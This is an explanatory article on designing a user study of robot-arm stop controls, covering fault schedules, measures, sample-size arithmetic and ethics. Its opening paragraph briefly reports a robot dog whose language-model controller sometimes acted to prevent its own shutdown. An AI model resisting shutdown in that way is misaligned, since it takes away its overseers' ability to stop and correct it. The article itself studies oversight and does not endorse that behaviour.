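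No published study appears to test whether a physical robot that learns from stops becomes harder to stop. The RLIF and *LaND* experiments used real robots, but they measured how well the robots did their tasks. The results on safe interruptibility, the off-switch game and obedience come from proofs and simulations, and a later version of the game, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), is also theoretical. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a robot dog whose language-model controller sometimes acted to prevent a shutdown, but the controller had not been trained with stops on that robot.

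Humanoids need such a test more than bench arms do. An arm's emergency stop can bypass everything the robot has learned, but Ding and colleagues' humanoid relies on its balance policy to come to a standstill. Its stop therefore depends partly on learned software, the kind of software a stop is meant to overrule. Engineers could at least freeze that policy after testing it, so that nothing the robot learns at work can change how it stops.

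## How should an oversight mechanism be tested with real users?

Suppose engineers have given the block-sorting arm a new stop that responds to touch and voice, and they want to know whether it works better than a conventional button. They need to test both on newcomers, because colleagues know how the controls work and expect the arm to fail. They also need to use faults the newcomers can't predict and decide beforehand what counts as better.

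### A test of two stop controls

The participants are adults who have never used a robot arm, and the researchers randomly assign each to one control. In the touch-and-voice group, the arm halts when someone says "stop" or touches it unexpectedly. In the button group, it halts when someone presses a large red button beside the board. A finished robot would have both controls, but testing them separately shows what each can do alone.

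In both groups, a researcher behind a curtain holds a separate emergency stop, and the arm limits its own force. If someone in the button group grabs the arm and triggers the force limit, the researchers record the grab but don't count it as a success for the button. They also record any shouts that the arm doesn't respond to, because these show what people try before they have learned a control.

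The researcher explains that each block belongs in the hole of its own colour, that the arm sometimes makes mistakes and that the participant may stop it at any time, but doesn't explain how to stop it. The only help is whatever label the finished product would carry.

Many studies start with practice instead. Wang and colleagues let people move the arm around, showed them a correction and then had them make one themselves. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) began with five minutes of joystick training. Practice makes sense in a study of skilled use, but here it would remove the visitor's first attempt without training, which is the moment that matters most.

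The test would need far fewer people if everyone used both controls instead of just one. *Have I Got the Power?* (Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which putting every participant through both conditions reduces the number needed from 152 to 40. But people can use a robot for the first time only once, and what they learn with the first control affects how they use the second.

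Each session consists of 64 attempts, 16 of them with a planned fault:

| Stage | What happens | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts 1–8 | One fault, at a random point | Whether a newcomer can stop the arm straight away |
| Attempts 9–64 | 15 more faults, in random order | How people do as they gain experience |
| After the session | Questionnaires | How the control felt to use |
| Four weeks later | Another 64 attempts in a new order, with no reminder | What people remember |
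| After both sessions | The researchers retrain the arm on the recordings | Whether the stops helped it learn |

The arm may head for the wrong hole, release a block beside the right hole or swing towards a rubber hand on the board. The fault may begin early or late in the movement. The researchers use each random order once in each group, so that neither control is tested on easier faults.

The 48 attempts without a fault matter too, because someone who stopped the arm every time would catch every fault but never let the arm place a block.

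One in four of the robot's attempts goes wrong in this test, which probably keeps people more alert than a nearly perfect robot would. To find out whether attention lapses when faults are rare, the researchers would need a separate group who each see a single fault in a long session. That group would have to be large, because each person would supply only one result.

### What to measure

In this test, a stop counts as a correction. The researchers need several measures, because a control can improve one and worsen another:

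| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Missed corrections | Share of planned faults that the person didn't stop |
| Unnecessary corrections | Share of fault-free attempts that the person stopped |
| Time to a safe state | Time from when the fault becomes visible until the arm is still |
| Later task success | Share of new attempts that the retrained robot completes alone |
| Workload | NASA-TLX questionnaire |
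| Usability | System Usability Scale (SUS) |
| Trust | Person's estimate of the robot's reliability, minus the true figure |

When a correction is missed, either the person never objected or they objected and the arm didn't respond. Two people should check the video of every miss to see which happened. The engineers need a better detector if most misses were shouts that the software didn't recognise, but that won't help if most were faults that nobody noticed. The researchers should also count the times the arm stopped when nobody had asked it to, which aren't the participant's mistakes.

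To measure how quickly users stop the robot after a fault, researchers first have to decide when the fault became visible. They can show recordings of the faults to other people, ask them to press a key as soon as they see something wrong, and use the median time of the key presses for each fault as the starting point.

Some faults have no stopping time because nobody stopped them, and leaving these out of the average can make the worse control look better. Suppose 10 of 20 people stop the arm after 2 seconds with one control, and the rest never do. With the other control, 18 of 20 stop it after 3 seconds. The first control has the shorter average stopping time, but after 3 seconds only 50% of people have stopped the arm with it, compared with 90% with the other. The researchers should therefore report the share of faults that people have stopped after 1 second, 2 seconds, and so on.

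The arm follows a fixed plan during the sessions, so the retraining happens afterwards. The researchers train a fresh copy of the same policy on each person's recordings and let it attempt the task alone, with blocks in new positions. Training a single copy on everyone's recordings would give only one result per control, however many people took part. A stop doesn't show the right movement, so the learning rule has to use the timing of the stops.

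The robot should replay each demonstration several times, because one success could be luck. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), eight people recorded 168 demonstrations using three teaching methods, and the researchers replayed each demonstration at least three times. A control method that people learn quickly won't necessarily produce good training data. *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) therefore measured people's practice time separately from the success of the resulting policies.

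In the NASA-TLX, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The SUS has ten statements about ease of use, half positive and half negative, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). To score it, researchers subtract 1 from each answer to a positive statement, subtract each answer to a negative statement from 5, add up the results and multiply the total by 2.5. The score runs from 0 to 100, and someone who answers 3 throughout gets 50.

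To measure trust, researchers can ask users two questions: "Out of 100 attempts, how many would the arm get right without help?" and "If you tried to stop it 100 times, how often would it stop?" Suppose the stop works 90% of the time and someone answers 99. They overestimate its reliability by 9 percentage points and may put a hand somewhere unsafe. An ordinary trust questionnaire can show which control people trust more, but not whether they trust a control too much.

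### Liking a control

People can strongly prefer an interface that makes them no more accurate. In *Happily Error After* (Wozniak, Stower and colleagues, 2023), 56 people corrected a robot arm's mistakes, both with a virtual-reality headset and with an ordinary screen, mouse and keyboard. A toy hammer, screwdriver and banana lay on a table, and the researchers made the robot overlook one of them. Participants had to work out which one the robot had missed, add a virtual copy in the right place and watch a virtual robot pick it up. They could then send the same movement to the real arm. Everyone did this four times with each interface, the first time as practice.

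Participants chose virtual reality by a wide margin as the easier and more useful interface, and as the one they would rather use again (p < 0.001 for each). One wrote that it "had more accurate object placement", but measured accuracy did not differ significantly. The measure compared only the centres of the objects and ignored their rotation, so it may have missed a small advantage.

The preference had some basis. People needed fewer tries to add the missing object in virtual reality than on the screen, and they got faster with practice only in virtual reality. People who began with the screen were also faster at placing the object when they switched to virtual reality. But in the practice attempt, adding the object took 81 seconds on average in virtual reality and 35 on the screen. If these had been stop controls, newcomers would have been slower with the one people preferred.

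Each person in the stop test should use only one control, because people in the study added the object faster with whichever interface they used second.

User preference is especially weak evidence that a stop control works, because people don't mark it down for faults they didn't notice or failures they never experienced. If a stop fails once in every 50 uses and each person uses it 16 times, about 72% of people (0.98¹⁶) will finish the session without a failure and can honestly give the control top marks.

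Conversely, Smith and colleagues' participants corrected a robot faster when it shared control with them, but there was no clear evidence that they found this easier.

Questionnaires have to suit both controls. Wozniak and colleagues adapted one on presence, the feeling of being inside a scene, but people's answers about the screen were too inconsistent to use. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022), in *Crisis Ahead?*, warn that researchers in human-robot interaction sometimes write their own questionnaires without checking that the questions measure what they should. The NASA-TLX and the SUS are safer choices because many researchers have used them.

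### How many people does it take?

The number of participants needed depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. Without an earlier comparison of the two controls, they have to estimate that difference from a related study. In Wang and colleagues' study of when people correct a robot, people missed an average of 11.27% of failures with one robot (standard deviation 10.57 percentage points) and 2.81% with another (3.22 points). The rates for the two robots may be swapped, but the size of the difference is the same either way.

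The effect size, d, is the difference divided by the typical spread between people:

d = (11.27 − 2.81) / √((10.57² + 3.22²) / 2) = 8.46 / 7.81 ≈ 1.08

The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² + 1 = 15.7 / d² + 1

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. The extra person is a small correction for estimating the spread from the sample. With d at 1.08, the formula gives 14.5, so each group needs 15 people. Halving the effect to 0.54 raises the result to 54.8, or 55 people per group.

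The researchers should plan for 55. The borrowed figure comes from comparing a robot that usually fails with one that usually succeeds, and two stop controls may well differ less. Published effects also tend to be too large, because journals prefer significant results and a small study is most likely to reach significance when chance has exaggerated the effect.

Small studies are common in this field. Leichtmann and colleagues cite four reviews of human-robot research in which the median study had between 21 and 37 participants. They also describe a team that doubted its own study of 42 people and repeated it with 140, 200 and 396 people. All three repeats failed to reproduce most of the original results. Bartlett and colleagues found 68 experiments at two conferences, and only five reported a calculation of this kind.

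Some people won't return for the second session. If one in five drops out, the researchers have to start with 69 people per group to finish with 55.

Detecting a modest difference in how many people stop the first fault takes even more participants, because each person gives only one yes or no, which is less informative than a rate over 16 faults. Detecting a rise from 60% to 90% takes about 32 people per group, but a rise from 80% to 90% takes about 200.

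Testing seven measures also increases the risk of a false positive. If the controls were equally good and the measures were independent, the tests would still have a 30% chance of finding at least one significant difference (1 − 0.95⁷). The researchers should therefore choose one main measure and publish their plan beforehand, as Wozniak and colleagues did with their hypotheses. A sensible plan would count the new stop as better if it reduces missed corrections in the first session without raising unnecessary ones by more than, say, five percentage points.

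### Why 64 attempts are not 64 results

A participant who never realises that the arm responds to speech may miss many of their 16 faults for that one reason. Counting those faults as 16 independent results would make a single misunderstanding look like strong evidence against the control.

Researchers can estimate how many independent results their data are worth:

effective results = people × faults / (1 + (faults − 1) × ρ)

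Here, ρ describes how similar one person's results are to each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical). With 55 people, 16 faults each and ρ at 0.3, the 880 results are worth only 160 independent ones:

| People | Faults per person | Recorded results | Effective results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 16 | 880 | 160 |
| 55 | 32 | 1,760 | 171 |
| 110 | 16 | 1,760 | 320 |

Doubling the length of the session adds almost nothing, while doubling the number of people doubles the evidence.

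The simplest solution is to calculate one miss rate per person and compare 55 rates with 55 rates. Wang and colleagues did this for missed corrections, though not for their timing results. A mixed-effects model keeps the individual attempts but allows for differences between people:

log-odds of a miss = b₀ + b₁ × control + b₂ × session + u + w

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a miss to the chance of no miss. The variable "control" is 0 for the button and 1 for touch and voice, so b₁ is the effect of the new control. Likewise, b₂ is the change between sessions. The term u is one person's general tendency to miss faults, and w is how hard a particular fault is to spot.

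The software assumes that u follows a bell curve centred on zero and estimates the curve's width from the data. If people vary widely, the estimate of b₁ becomes less certain, as it should.

For example, if b₀ is −2.06, b₁ is −1.49 and the other terms are zero, a typical person misses 11.3% of faults with the button and 2.8% with touch and voice. A less attentive person, with u at 1, misses 26% and 7%. Switching from the button to touch and voice lowers the log-odds of a miss by 1.49 for both people, even though their miss rates differ greatly.

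The model can also use data from people who miss the second session. As written, it assumes that the control has the same effect in both sessions. To test whether the gap between the controls changes over the four weeks, the researchers must add the term b₃ × control × session. The sample-size formula doesn't cover that test. *Bloom* (2025), a study of using language models to help people change their behaviour, treats such a formula as an upper limit for simple comparisons in a mixed-effects model and notes that comparing changes over time would require a full simulation. The researchers would generate thousands of artificial datasets with a known effect, analyse each one and count how often the model detected the effect.

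### Deception and staged danger

Researchers who plan faults may be tempted to lie to participants about what the robot is doing. Wang and colleagues misled participants about whether the robot was learning and how participants would be paid. An ethics board approved the study, and the researchers explained the deception at the end.

The stop test can avoid most of this. The researchers can truthfully say that they will use each session to train the robot later. They don't have to say at first that they planned some of the mistakes, but they should explain this after the second session, four weeks later, because explaining it sooner would spoil that session. Anyone who doesn't return should receive the explanation in writing.

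This plan doesn't test whether people change how they stop a robot as it improves in front of them. Sophie's players changed how they taught when they saw that their teaching was working, so people may also change how they stop a robot. Studying this requires a later trial with a robot that really learns during the session, which would give the researchers less control over its mistakes.

The researchers have to stage the danger more carefully than the learning. They expect people to miss some faults, so every fault must end harmlessly even if nobody reacts. The arm should move slowly and carry soft blocks. The hand on the board should be clearly recognisable as rubber, because a participant who believed they had let someone get hurt could leave badly shaken. The consent form should warn of sudden movements without revealing when they will happen, and participants should be able to leave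 at any time without losing their payment.

These precautions make the test less realistic. Someone watching a slow arm approach a rubber hand isn't as frightened as they would be if the hand were their own. The test can show that people understand the control and use it in time under mild pressure, but not whether they could use it in a panic.

### Hidden operators and working detectors

In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden operator could listen for objections and stop the arm, so designers could try out a voice stop before the software exists. But the operator understands polite requests, half-finished sentences and alarmed looks that software may miss.

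Suppose people object to 95% of faults. An operator who recognises every objection would leave 5% of the faults unstopped. Software that recognises 90% of the objections would stop the arm for 85.5% of the faults (0.95 × 0.90) and miss 14.5%, nearly three times as many. The stopping times from the first study wouldn't apply to the software either, because they include the operator's reaction time instead of the software's.

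A hidden operator is therefore most useful early on, for finding out which words and touches the stop should recognise. The engineers can then run the recordings through their software to see which objections it detects. The recordings don't show what people do when the arm fails to respond. Some might shout louder, which could help the software detect them, while others might stop talking and grab the arm. The full comparison with the button needs the working stop and new participants.

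### Who takes part

Leichtmann and colleagues point out that studies of human-robot interaction often rely on students and on people from wealthy Western countries. All 12 participants in *How to Train Your Robots?* were computer science or engineering students aged 19 to 29, and half considered themselves experts in training robots. A way of stopping the robot that works for them may not work for a retired person at home.

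Entry requirements can exclude the people who most need a test. Wang and colleagues accepted only people who could stand for up to an hour, spoke fluent English and weren't colour-blind. This was reasonable for their experiment, but a finished stop control has to work for someone in a wheelchair who can't reach the arm, or someone whose speech the software doesn't understand. A person with a tremor might set off the touch stop by accident. Unless the blocks also have patterns, someone who can't tell red from green might not notice a wrong hole, however good the control is.

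Adding a few such people to the main sample won't reveal much, because the average will hide their results. The researchers should recruit them separately and describe each failure in detail. One person who can reach neither the arm nor the button is enough to show a design problem.

A small test in which nobody fails doesn't show that failures are rare. If ten wheelchair users all stop the first fault, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, the upper 95% confidence limit. If 60 users all stop it, that limit falls to about 5%.

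Bartlett and colleagues accept small samples when a group is too hard to recruit in large numbers, provided that researchers admit how uncertain the results are. They also see an ethical problem in taking up vulnerable people's time for a study that is unlikely to find much. Involving these people while the design can still change would make better use of their time.

### Would a short lesson do as well?

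Researchers at King's College London have trained people to suit the robot, whereas designers usually try to make a control suit people. The researchers guide novices using machine teaching, a method that works out mathematically which examples would best teach a particular learning algorithm.

Aoyama and Howard (2021), in *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills*, had 32 people teach a simulated pendulum by choosing two examples of its position and speed. The training group saw a score for their choice:

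score = 100 × |sin ω|

The angle ω measures how different the two examples are for the learning algorithm. Examples at right angles score 100, while examples 10° apart score 17 because the second adds little new information.

People who saw the score improved their examples significantly more than the others did (p = 0.009), though the pendulum's own improvement fell just short of significance (p = 0.062). When the score was removed, the people who had seen it lost their advantage on the skill they had practised but still chose better examples for a different skill (p = 0.029). It's hard to see why training would help only with the skill people hadn't practised, and with 32 participants, chance may have played a part.

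*Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025) and *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (Zhu, Sun and Howard, 2024) report larger gains. In the 2024 study, 32 people taught a simulated arm and another 32 taught a real one. Participants drew arrows to show the arm how to move from various positions. The training group then saw the correct arrow beside their own, over eight rounds.

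Zhu and colleagues report that the error in what the robot learned fell by 79% on average. This figure averages 69% in simulation and 88% on the real arm, both from the last round with guidance. The results without guidance are a better measure of what people had learned. In simulation, the error was 51% lower than at the start on the same skill and 50% lower on a new one. On the real arm, it was 77% lower on the new skill. People therefore learned something they could apply to a new skill, but the researchers tested them only straight after the training.

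In the 2025 study, 20 people used a slider to reward a robot arm's movements, and half of them also saw the ideal reward. After training, their rewards for a new skill were 64% closer to the ideal. The robot's error on that skill fell by 70%, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The study didn't show that better teaching reliably improves the robot, so the stop test has to measure the retrained robot directly.

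Sun and colleagues also seem to have treated repeated answers as independent. They report a p-value of about 10⁻¹³ for the improvement in rewards on the practised skill. A Wilcoxon test comparing ten people before and after training can't give a p-value below about 0.002. They probably ran the test on all 80 rewards, eight from each person.

These studies taught people to give good examples, not to stop a robot quickly, but their results still suggest a fair objection to the original test. If newcomers did better with touch and voice than with a button, a minute's explanation of the button might have removed the difference.

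The researchers can check this by adding a third group. A researcher shows these people the button and has them press it twice while the arm is moving. They then do the same two sessions as everyone else. With 55 people in each group, the test needs 165 people. A fourth group could have a lesson on touch and voice, which would let the researchers test whether a lesson helps one control more than the other. Detecting a difference of the same size would then take about twice as many people per group, or 440 in all.

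If the lesson makes the button as good as the new touch and voice stop, a factory has little reason to buy the new stop, since all of its workers can take the lesson. If people have forgotten the lesson four weeks later, the factory will have to repeat it or choose the control that people can use without it. Visitors won't have had the lesson, so a robot used around the public should have whichever control works better for the untrained groups.
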